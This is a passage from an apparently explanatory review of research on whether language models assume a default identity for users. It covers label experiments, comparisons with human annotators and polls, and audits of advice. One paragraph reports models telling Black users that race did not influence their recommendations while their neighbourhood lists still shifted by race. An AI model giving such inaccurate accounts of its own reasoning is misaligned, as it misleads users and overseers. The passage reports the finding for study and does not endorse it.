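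The labels "man" and "straight" gave replies nearest to the unlabelled reply in all three models. For race, the nearest label was "White" in GPT-4 and Mixtral but "Black" in LLaMA-2. Only LLaMA-2's differences between labels were statistically significant, so the one race result that is clearly more than noise goes against the expected default. Kumar and colleagues suggest that diverse training data or efforts to reduce racial bias may explain this result, but these are guesses. If the nearest label did reveal a model's default assumption, it would follow that LLaMA-2 assumes the people writing to it are Black.

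The result for "straight" is easier to interpret than Tan and Lee's results for middle categories, because the only alternative was "queer", so "straight" can't be closest to the baseline just by being in the middle. But some of the poems suggest another reason for its closeness. Asked for a haiku about mountains by a straight writer, GPT-4 produced peaks that soar "straight to the sky". For a male writer, it put "man's dreams" among the stars. In both cases the model used the label's word in another everyday sense and wrote an ordinary poem. "Queer" and "non-binary" are harder to use this way, so part of the distance between labels may come from vocabulary.

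### Stories about "a person"

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked ChatGPT for stories about a person buying a car, getting through college, applying for jobs or having experiences. They then replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". They collected 40 stories for each wording, ten per prompt, and the label again described a character. They read the stories for names, pronouns, goals and difficulties instead of computing distances.

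The stories about "a person" were more generic than the rest. Their heroes faced rejections, haggled over prices and sought personal growth. In the other stories, non-binary characters were often misgendered, women met obstacles related to their gender, and some men provided for their families. ChatGPT used "she" in 22 of the "person" stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in 3.

This counts against a single male default. The pronouns alone would fit a blend of stories about women and stories about men, since an even split could easily produce 22 to 15. The content fits less well, because 22 stories written the way ChatGPT writes about a woman should contain the same gender-related obstacles, and the "person" stories were plainer on the whole. The better explanation is that ChatGPT chose a pronoun because an English story usually needs one, and gender otherwise had little effect on the story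 unless the prompt named one and so made it part of the subject. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 40 stories per wording and the researchers' own reading of them.

In ChatGPT's stories, "Alex" was the most common name for men and for non-binary characters, while women were mostly given names like Emma, Sarah and Amelia. If other models name characters similarly, the name itself may have helped make "male" the nearest label for Alex in Tan and Lee's results.

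Fiction allows a more direct test, because the researcher can count what the model wrote. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) recommends sampling many synopses for a sitcom and recording how often the lead is a man. Such counts vary widely. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people using only answers to a personality test. Llama 3.2 3B made all of them men, and Llama 3.1 70B made 78 per cent of them men. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) covers eight models and 22 social roles. The models gave answers equivalent to 44 per cent male when asked outright who usually fills these roles, but the figure was 66 per cent when they generated media featuring the same roles. The same model can evidently have different gender defaults in different tasks, and ChatGPT's lean towards "she" should not be taken as typical.

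### Newer models

Experiments on models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed Tan and Lee's design instead of repeating it. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano rate their emotional reactions to news headlines while playing one of 12 characters who differed in race, gender and age. The models gave Black characters more negative emotions than White ones in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons. The study also collected replies with no character, but they can't be used to find which label changes the reply least, because only the no-character prompt told the model to imagine that it was capable of emotions. AlDahoul and colleagues warn that, because of this difference in wording, any gap can't be attributed to identity alone.

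Even with matched wording, a model given no character would still speak as an AI assistant, which another line of research calls its "default persona". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the internal activity of three open models when they play many roles and when they play none. On the dimension along which the roles differ most, the assistant is almost at one end of the range. Distance from a no-character baseline would therefore largely measure how far a character is from an AI assistant. Tan and Lee avoided this problem by having the model play Blake in every version.

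Two studies put the label on the user, and both suggest that a model given no label often replies without reference to identity. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) put 50 mental health questions to a model three times each: with no identity, with the asker described as straight, and with an LGBTQIA+ identity. In one case, the reply to a gay man generalised about how gay men cope, while the unlabelled reply and the reply to a straight asker both kept to the problem, suggesting that the model did not treat the straight label as relevant.

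In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" before social media posts by people in distress and had six models reply. Unlike Tan and Lee, they used placebo labels, and their 15 labels included "student" and "teacher" for this purpose. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply blamed the writer's distress on the stated identity when the post had given no reason to.

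The newest models in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, did this most. On 654 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, Gemini blamed the identity in 14.4 per cent of its replies to immigrants and 5.2 per cent of those to Black writers. The rate was below 1 per cent for White, straight, cisgender and Christian writers, and also for students and teachers. With no label it was 1.7 per cent, presumably because the judge made mistakes or Gemini guessed at an identity. The low rate for White writers doesn't show that Gemini took the unlabelled writers for White, any more than the low rate for teachers shows that it took them for teachers.

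The label nearest to Gemini's baseline was "bisexual", at 1.8 per cent, a difference of one post in 654. The ranking also depends on what the researcher counts. Goel and colleagues recorded how often the replies recommended a service for the writer's group, such as a helpline for LGBTQ+ people. Averaged over the six models, this happened in 0.5 per cent of unlabelled replies, 0.2 per cent of replies to White writers and 0.8 per cent of replies to immigrants. By that measure "immigrant" is as near to the baseline as "White", but in the same replies it changed the explanation of the writer's distress more than any other label did.

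## Comparing unlabelled answers with those of real groups of people

In the experiments so far, the model supplied both sides of the comparison, its unlabelled replies and its labelled ones. If it has a distorted idea of how immigrants or atheists talk, the distances are distorted too, and the data give no sign of it. Another design uses people as the reference. Researchers take questions that people of known race, gender and age have already answered, put them to a model with no identity stated, and look for the group whose answers the model's most resemble. For a group *g*, they measure

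H(*g*) = distance between the model's unlabelled answers and the answers of real people in *g*.

The search for the nearest label uses D(*g*), the distance between the unlabelled answers and the model's own answers under the label *g*.

Comparing a model's answers with people's only works for questions on which people differ and no answer is simply correct, so most studies use opinion polls or ratings of how offensive or polite a text is. The model answers as another respondent, so any identity its answers suggest is the respondent's, not that of the user asking the questions.

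### Ratings of comments and emails

Schäfer and colleagues made this comparison with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and 3,717 emails rated for politeness, and kept three people's ratings of each text. The texts came from POPQUORN, a collection of ratings by 1,484 people who gave their gender, race, age, occupation and education. The researchers measured the distance between a model and an annotator as the absolute difference between their ratings, so a model that gives a comment 2 out of 5 is two points from an annotator who gives it 4. They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of the annotator adds to the distance when the others stay fixed, allowing for texts that are hard to rate and annotators with unusual rating habits.

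Both models' offensiveness ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.15. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, so a forty-year age difference adds up to roughly the racial gap or more. On politeness, both models were 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to people with more education than to those who had not finished high school, but the latter group gave only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings. Gender and occupation made no significant difference.

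These effects are small. All the characteristics together explained between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent of the variation in distance, so knowing an annotator's race, age and education would barely help predict how close the models would come to that person's ratings.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) also found the racial gap. They tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the unlabelled ratings of all nine were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. But Schäfer and colleagues also used the POPQUORN dataset, so the two studies could agree because of something peculiar to that dataset.

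Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 ratings from five collections. The difference in how closely the models matched Black and White annotators was the only group difference that appeared in all five. The models were closer to women in four collections and to men in the fifth. Race and gender helped very little in predicting whether a model and an annotator would choose the same rating. How hard the text was to rate and how readily the annotator took offence mattered much more. The racial gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors, which makes it the best-supported group difference in this line of work.

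### A star sign moves the ratings as far as a race

When Schäfer and colleagues compared labels on the same texts, the race in the assigned profile made little difference. Their placebo profiles, which gave a height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys, help explain why that result is hard to interpret.

| Average shift from the unlabelled rating, in points | Identity profile | Placebo profile |
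|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The placebo figures are averages calculated from the published breakdown. In three of the four rows, the irrelevant facts changed the ratings at least as much as the identity did. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 points when the profile said "non-binary" and by 0.18 when it said "male", but they also moved by 0.29 when the star sign was Cancer.

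This is presumably part mention effect and part noise. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with the models' default settings, so the amount of noise is unknown. They point out that the placebo shifts show no pattern from one value to the next, whereas some identity shifts do. The clearest case is Claude's politeness ratings, which moved by 0.16 points for profiles aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, while no placebo value moved them by more than 0.21. Most of the other differences between identity labels are no larger than the differences between star signs. Ranking labels by how little they move the ratings therefore provides very little evidence of a default persona, and Schäfer and colleagues were right not to name one on that basis.

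Even with no noise, the label comparison and the human comparison could give different results. Suppose a model's unlabelled ratings average 2.0, while White annotators average 1.9 and Black annotators 2.3. The closest human group is the White annotators. Now suppose the model averages 1.8 when told that it is White and 2.1 when told that it is Black. The closest label is "Black". The first comparison measures the distance from 2.0 to the model's labelled averages, and the second measures the distance to the human averages. They are guaranteed to agree only if the model's labelled answers match those of the real group, in which case D(*g*) and H(*g*) are equal. Researchers can check whether the answers match.

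### Earth mover's distance

Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used 23 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3), with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite emails are and how intimate tweets are. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

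Occhipinti and colleagues read off the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers and compared it with the share of a group's annotators who chose each answer. Their measure of how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, is called *earth mover's distance*. On a five-point scale there is a simple way to calculate it. For each of the first four points, add up the share of answers at or below that point in both distributions, take the difference, and ignore its sign. The sum of the four differences is the distance. The largest possible value is 4, when all the answers in one distribution sit at one end of the scale and all those in the other sit at the opposite end. Dividing by 4 and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score:

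*s* = 1 − (earth mover's distance) / 4

Here is the calculation for the Reddit comment described earlier, about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment.

| Share of answers at or below | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no label | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
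| Difference | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.97, so the similarity is 1 − 0.97/4, or 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the four women, so on this comment the unlabelled model's answers are closer to the men's.

The unlabelled distribution is also closer to the one the model produced when told that it was a man (a distance of 1.02) than to the one it produced when told that it was a woman (2.27). The "man" label raised the similarity to the real men from 0.76 to 0.91. The "woman" label raised the similarity to the real women only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model then gave a probability of 0.84 to "not offensive at all", which two of the four women had chosen. Eight people's ratings of one comment can't support conclusions about men and women in general, but they show that a high score requires probabilities close to the shares of people who chose each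 answer.

### Whose ratings the unlabelled models match

With no label, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 corresponds to moving about a third of the model's probability by one point on the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was also closer to college graduates than to people with a high school education or less. On offensiveness alone, though, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to the less educated group. Base models mostly resembled the oldest annotators, and instruction-tuned models mostly the youngest. The gap between men and women was under 0.01.

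The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction. Often only one Black annotator rated a text, so the human distribution puts all its weight on one answer, and a model that spreads its probability over several answers can't match it well. Five White annotators produce a more spread-out distribution, which is easier to match. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen annotator per group for each text. Most of the gaps for base models shrank a great deal, and a few reversed. The racial gap shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model.

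A model could match White annotators most closely without adopting a White persona by default, if it had simply learned the prevailing view of what is offensive. White people supplied about three quarters of the offensiveness ratings that Schäfer and colleagues used, so the overall average is largely theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, White annotators' average rating was 0.018 below the overall average, and Black annotators' was 0.052 above it. A model that gave exactly the overall average would therefore be almost three times as far from the Black average as from the White one. Under either explanation, the result is bad for Black readers who rely on such a model to moderate comments.

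The absence of a gender default needs the same caution. Men and women rated these texts almost identically on average, which Schäfer and colleagues mention as a possible reason for finding no gender effect. If men and women give the same answers, a model that treated every annotator as a man would match the women just as well. Comparing a model's answers with those of real groups can therefore reveal a default only on questions where the groups differ. This is a serious limitation, because gender defaults show up readily in stories, where a character needs a pronoun.

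### When the label moves a model away from the group

Occhipinti and colleagues also calculated whether telling a model that it belonged to a group brought its ratings closer to that group's real ratings than giving it no label. In base models, the label brought ratings closer on average for every group. In instruction-tuned models, it brought them closer for White annotators and for men, but moved them further away for several other groups. The "Black" label lowered similarity to Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness, the latter being like moving 30 per cent of the probability one point in the wrong direction. Labelling the model as both "Black" and "woman" lowered similarity on offensiveness by 0.087.

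The "Black" label raised the offensiveness ratings by 0.080, which was in the right direction but more than the real difference of 0.052. The "woman" label raised them by 0.039, although real women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the labels bring out a stereotype that certain groups take offence easily.

Their results also suggest that part of the harm doesn't depend on which group a label names. On offensiveness, the more a label raised a model's ratings, the more similarity it lost, whichever group it named (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, larger increases went with greater similarity. Unlabelled models rated the emails at 0.38 on average where people gave 0.58, so almost any increase made the ratings more accurate. Most labels did raise them, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction in which the group really differs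 from the average. A label can evidently bring a model closer to a group by correcting a general error unrelated to that group. The stereotype explains why some labels change the ratings more than others, and a mention effect may explain why so many change them in the same direction.

The wording of the label does not explain this result. When the character stated its own identity in a mock interview, the effect in instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups. Sun and colleagues applied the label to a third person, asking questions such as how offensive "a White person" would find the text, and got mixed results. The label improved GPT-3.5's predictions of Black annotators' offensiveness ratings and made no difference to GPT-4's, but it worsened both models' predictions of Black annotators' politeness ratings.

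This is a problem for the nearest-label inference, which assumes that the labelled reply shows how the model treats a member of the group. If an instruction-tuned model's unlabelled ratings already matched those of Black annotators exactly, adding "Black" to the prompt would probably still raise the ratings, so the label would appear distant from the unlabelled baseline. A researcher who saw only the model's output would conclude that its unlabelled ratings resembled those of Black annotators least.

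The inference could be defended as a claim about the model's idea of a group, which may be wrong, but this defence requires a stated identity and an assumed one to have the same effect. A model that assumed, without being told, that its annotator was Black might then apply the same stereotype with or without the label. The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is a reason to doubt that the effects are the same, because it fits the earlier suggestion that training makes models react differently when a prompt states a race.

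### Opinion polls

The similarity score that Occhipinti and colleagues used comes from an earlier study of political and social opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to compare the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it included both base models and models trained on human feedback.

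The base models came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, and to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. For example, the base model ada had a similarity of 0.81 to very conservative respondents and 0.80 to liberals, while text-davinci-003 had 0.66 and 0.72. The training reversed which of these two groups the model was closer to, and also made it less similar to every group. Similarity fell mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, such as approving of Joe Biden, as if all Democrats agreed.

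The group that a model most resembled also changed with the topic. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which gave liberal answers on most topics, were closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group that a model resembled most overall was also the group it resembled most on a particular topic. For text-davinci-003, the two matched 57.5 per cent of the time. The figure should be much higher for a model that consistently answered like one sort of person.

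They then told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were playing, but by a similar amount for each group, so the models still represented some groups much better than others. As with the ratings of comments, the labelled answers were a poor substitute for asking people.

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's unlabelled answers with its imitations of party supporters, rather than with answers from real people. The researchers gave ChatGPT the 62 questions of the Political Compass, an online test of political views, with no identity stated, and again with instructions to answer as an average Democrat or an average Republican. They repeated every version 100 times with the questions in random order, averaged the answers, and measured how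 well the answers under each party label predicted the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled answers correlated with those given as a Democrat. Similar tests for other countries found a lean towards Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK. According to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, the research used ChatGPT version 3.5 in spring 2023.

This study applies the label comparison to politics, and it was careful for its date. Motoki and colleagues averaged out much of the noise, tried "radical" versions of both parties to see whether the relation changed as expected, and used politically neutral questions as a placebo. But ChatGPT generated both the Democrat and the Republican answers. If it exaggerates Republican views, its unlabelled answers will look further from those of real Republicans than they are. The Political Compass also has no middle option, so a model can't choose a neutral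 answer.

Motoki and colleagues added a human reference in a later paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2025), which compared ChatGPT's values with those of the average American and found that they differ. They also found that the strength and direction of ChatGPT's political lean in text and images depend on the theme, much as Santurkar and colleagues had found for older models, so "ChatGPT leans left" is too simple a description.

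### The Finnish default

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares models' unlabelled answers with those of people in different countries, as earlier work did with polls of Americans, and also includes the models' own labelled answers. It uses ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as respect for authority, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Political scientists combine the answers into two scores, one from survival to self-expression and one from tradition to secularism, and use them to place 107 countries and territories on a map. Tao and colleagues put the same questions to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and May 2024. They asked the models to answer as "an average human being", or a similar phrase, in the unlabelled version, and as someone born and living in a given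 country in the labelled version.

On this map, GPT-4o's unlabelled answers were 0.20 from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra, 0.45 from the Netherlands and 4.10 from Jordan, the furthest country. Naming the country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that population's in most cases. The average distance across all 107 countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and Jordan's fell to 0.36.

Without an identity label, GPT-4o answered almost exactly like the Finnish public, with a distance of 0.20 between their answers. When it was prompted to answer as a Finn, the distance rose to 2.43. The distance also rose by about 2 for each of Andorra, Switzerland and Luxembourg.

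GPT-4o's unlabelled answers are 0.20 from those of real Finns, while its answers under the "Finland" label are 2.43 from them, so the two sets of GPT-4o's answers must be at least 2.23 apart. That is nearly as far as the unlabelled answers were from the average country. Someone who saw only the model's answers would see that the "Finland" label changed them a great deal and would rule out a Finnish default, even though no population on the map is closer to the unlabelled answers. Tao and colleagues don't explain the change. The label could plausibly make the model exaggerate how Nordic Finns are, but the published distances don't show in which direction its answers moved.

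These results are out of date for particular models. The closest country changed with every version, from Sweden for GPT-3.5 to Australia for GPT-4, the Netherlands for GPT-4 Turbo and Finland for GPT-4o, so there is no reason to expect it to stay the same in the next one. All four are rich, mostly Protestant or English-speaking countries with tolerant values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) still cites Tao and colleagues' findings on these old models as evidence of a Western default. The ratings by Occhipinti and colleagues are much more recent, but they cover open-weight models and US categories, so they don't show which countries today's large commercial models resemble.

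### Resembling a group and assuming that the user belongs to it

The answers that GPT-4o's training produced happen to coincide with public opinion in Finland. This does not mean that they reflect a default assumption that users are Finnish. An assumption that users are Andorran would be even less plausible, since Andorra has fewer than 100,000 people. The same reasoning applies to White graduates and Democrats, although it is more tempting to infer a default assumption there because these groups are common among chatbot users in the US.

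Besides learning a group's opinions from the training text, a model can acquire them in other ways without assuming that it is talking to the group. Members of the group may have judged the sample answers. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled people who fit the published description of OpenAI's raters, who were mostly young and had college degrees, but they don't say that the raters caused the resemblance. Developers may also have chosen the model's values deliberately. A company that wants its chatbot to be tolerant of homosexuality will move it towards Finland on the map, even if the company didn't intend to match Finnish opinion.

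A model can also express opinions in a single reply that don't match its assumptions about who the user is. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a cousin. A chatbot might advise putting the loan in writing, which reflects a rather individualistic view of family, and recommend checking the rules on loans under Islamic law because it has assumed the user is Muslim. A values survey would detect the individualism but miss the assumption about religion.

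Survey answers also do not reliably predict what a model writes in free text. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) compared the stance that models chose in multiple-choice questions with the stance that researchers could more easily get them to express in free text. The two matched 51.5 per cent of the time, barely above chance. People mostly ask chatbots for help rather than for views on issues such as abortion, so a default assumption about the user is more likely to show in the advice they get.

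## Audits of advice given to users who state an identity

Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 requests for advice to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected the answers in February 2025. A program built the requests from interchangeable parts. In half of them, a high school senior gives their grades and test scores, adds a constraint such as cost, and asks for five US universities. In the other half, a new graduate moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago gives a budget and asks for five neighbourhoods.

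Some requests contained no sign of the user's race. Others ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". The rest only implied the user's race, through a sport, club or job that the models had listed as stereotypical of the group, or through a few phrases of dialect ("I be in school"). The table shows the percentage of students at the recommended universities who belonged to the user's group, as a simple average over the seven models.

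| User's group | Race not stated | Implied by dialect | Implied by interests | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.7 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| Black | 9.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| Hispanic | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 32.4 |
| Asian | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

When users said they were White, the White share rose by less than 2 percentage points. When they said they were Black or Hispanic, their group's share roughly tripled. The neighbourhood results look similar. Averaged over six of the models, stating the user's race moved the White share of residents from 45.0 to 45.8 per cent and the Black share from 10.4 to 37.0. (The published neighbourhood figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly duplicate its university figures, presumably by mistake, so this average omits them.)

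A list of neighbourhoods that reflects the user's race is not necessarily good. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that together contain only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents.

### Whether the unlabelled lists assume a White user

White users get much the same list whether or not they mention their race, while other users get a list that reflects theirs only if they disclose it. Kantharuban and colleagues attribute this to the models' default assumptions. The finding is solid, but several other causes would produce the same results.

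The measure somewhat favours the White label because each row tracks a different group, and the groups start from very different levels. A White share of 80 per cent can rise by at most 20 points, while a Black share of 9 per cent has far more room to rise. Tracking the White share under every label would be fairer. Kantharuban and colleagues plot this comparison and report that the White share falls more when other users disclose their race than it rises when White users do. "White" therefore still seems closest to the unlabelled baseline. But the measure does not show which universities are on the list. If the White label replaced all five with others that have a similar student body, the share would not change.

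Population base rates explain only part of the pattern. In the 2020 census, about 58 per cent of Americans were White and not Hispanic, compared with 80 per cent in the unlabelled university lists. This comparison is imperfect because the 80 per cent is an average across universities, not weighted by size, and the typical university that suits a given student's grades and budget may be whiter than the country. The comparison is cleaner for neighbourhoods. White residents make up less than a third of the population in each of the three cities, but 45 per cent in the neighbourhoods that the models recommended to users who didn't state their race.

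The unlabelled lists might instead be a blend of the labelled ones, with each group weighted by its share of the population. Under the White label, 81.3 per cent of the students are White, so a weight of 0.58 contributes 47.2 of the 79.7 points in the unlabelled average. The lists for everyone else would then have to be

(79.7 − 47.2) / 0.42 = 77 per cent White.

That is hardly possible. Users who say they are Black get universities where 28 per cent of the students are Black, so at most about 72 per cent can be White. Hispanic users get universities where 32 per cent of the students are Hispanic, so at most about 68 per cent can be White. Asian users are too small a group to make up the difference. These limits are approximate, since the four unlabelled shares add up to 103 per cent and the categories may overlap. But if the unlabelled lists are a blend, they probably give White users more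 weight than their share of the population.

Prestige is another possible explanation, but it fits most of the unlabelled lists poorly. Famous universities come up constantly in text about universities, so a model could recommend them to everyone without assuming anything about the user, and Kantharuban and colleagues' example of an unlabelled answer does list prestigious institutions. But only 4 per cent of the students at the universities in the average unlabelled list are Asian. At the most selective US universities the share is several times that, so most of the lists must have included less selective universities.

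A looser version of this explanation is still possible. The researchers added grades and budgets partly because they found that models given no details about the user kept repeating the same generic options. A stock answer for a new graduate in Chicago probably lists areas popular with young professionals. If those areas are whiter than the city as a whole, the stock answer will resemble the answer for White users even if the model has assumed nothing about race.

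The unlabelled requests were in Standard American English, which might itself have suggested a White user. If it did so strongly, switching to African American English should have changed the lists, but the Black share at the listed universities rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, because the researchers changed only a few phrases and left the rest in standard English. The models' explanations did change with dialect, so it was evidently a cue. The explanations emphasised part-time work more for Black users and lenient admissions more for Hispanic users, although the users' grades did not differ by group.

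The best interpretation of the university results is that the White label gives a model little to act on. The United States has historically Black universities and an official category of "Hispanic-serving" ones, and both terms are among the most distinctive words in the explanations for Black and Hispanic users. The most distinctive words for White users include "teaching", "engaged" and "warm". No recognised category of universities exists for White students, so a model that tries to "keep in mind" that a user is White has nothing obvious to add. The lists therefore can't establish a White default, though one may still exist.

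Kantharuban and colleagues also asked each model afterwards, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models rarely or never answered yes to White users, but almost always did to users of other races who had stated their race. These answers are unreliable, so they don't confirm that race made no difference for White users. When GPT-4o told Black users that race had not influenced its choice of neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods were still 15.9 per cent Black on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the request gave no sign of race.

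### Which identities a model uses to explain distress

Goel and colleagues looked for a label's effect in the wording of the reply, rather than in the places on a list as the university audit did. Besides the 654 Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, they used 153 Reddit posts by people in distress who did not mention suicide, and 500 posts about self-harm from a second collection. They excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status, so that any such information came from the label. Of the 15 labels, nine stated a marginalised identity, four stated a majority one (White, straight, cisgender or Christian), and two were placebos ("student" and "teacher").

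The labels hardly affected how safely the models responded to the posts about suicide and self-harm. The models differed greatly from each other, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk of suicide in about half of its replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 96 to 98 per cent. Within each model, though, the rates of recognising the risk and of giving a crisis line or similar resource differed by at most 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. Refusal rates also differed by at most 2 points in all but one case, and no model refused marginalised writers more often. By these measures every label is near the unlabelled baseline, so none stands out as a default.

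The explanations of the writer's distress did depend on the label. This table shows how often the two most affected models attributed the distress to the identity in the label, although nothing in the post connected the distress to that identity.

| Model and posts | Marginalised identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Reddit | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, second collection | 8.7% | 0.3% |
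| Qwen3.5-9B, Reddit | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, second collection | 8.9% | 0.2% |

Immigrants fared worst. In the second collection, 34 per cent of Gemini's replies and 20 per cent of Qwen's blamed their distress on being an immigrant. The change in wording could be small. In two nearly identical replies to the same post, the one to a White writer mentioned "financial worries", which the post had described, while the one to an immigrant mentioned "your immigration status" instead.

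The rate for "student" and "teacher" was never above 1.4 per cent, so the mere mention of a personal fact can't explain the results. The models treated some groups as an explanation for suffering and others as irrelevant. One of the researchers checked 50 of the automatic judgements behind these figures and agreed with 49.

When the post did not mention suicide, the six models blamed marginalised identities in 5.8 per cent of replies, compared with 1.9 per cent for the suicidal Reddit posts. A likely reason is that replies to someone in immediate danger follow a script, which leaves less room for interpretation. A prompt based on clinicians' advice, which set out what to do at each level of risk, also lowered the rate, to below 1 per cent in both collections, but the models then engaged less with the writer's identity in general.

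When a prompt states no identity, the reply can't blame one unless the model guesses it. The baseline is therefore close to zero whatever the model assumes about the writer, and the labels that score closest to it are the ones the model ignores. The measure shows which labels a model treats as significant, similar to what linguists call marked categories, but not which identity the model assumes by default.

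A label that affects one aspect of a reply may not affect another. The models recommended a service for the writer's own group, such as the Trevor Project, in 15 to 28 per cent of replies to gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers. In both collections of suicide and self-harm posts, they did so in under 3 per cent of replies to immigrants, even though they blamed immigrants' identity more than any other group's.

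### Longer answers for anyone who states a role

The labels "student" and "teacher" had little effect on how models explained distress, but other measures show a mention effect. The clearest case is *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which put 50 harmless medical questions to five open-weight models in May 2026: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question appeared once on its own and once after each of three statements about the user.

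| What the user says | Average length of the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 188 words |
| "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this." | 259 words |
| "As a physician, I need to know:" | 268 words |
| "I'm a pharmacology researcher studying this." | 268 words |

All five models gave the anonymous user the shortest answers. Sadi and colleagues report that answers were 45 to 47 per cent longer when the user claimed to be a patient or a physician, an estimate that apparently comes from a statistical model of the logarithm of length. The raw averages in the table give an increase of 38 to 43 per cent. Patients and physicians got answers of about the same length, although a physician presumably needs less explained.

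Answers for the three labels differ in length by at most 9 words, and all are at least 71 words longer than the baseline. "Patient" is the closest to the baseline, but this does not show that the models assume a patient is asking. If a model had already assumed this, stating it should not have made the answer a third longer.

Sadi and colleagues added the same three statements to 50 questions about everyday hazards, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and counted the answers that contained a safety warning. Warnings appeared in 90.8 per cent of answers to anonymous users, 89.6 per cent for researchers, 94.4 per cent for physicians and 99.2 per cent for patients. On this measure, the label nearest to the anonymous baseline changed to "researcher", while "patient" was furthest from it. The patient's statement mentions a new prescription, which may itself call for caution, so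 the result may reflect more than the word "patient".

All three statements in the study concern medicine, so it is limited evidence about mention effects in general. It doesn't show, for example, that "I'm a teacher" would lengthen an answer about a drug. Sadi and colleagues also measured the length of answers rather than their quality, and a longer answer may just contain more padding.

### Mention effects in code

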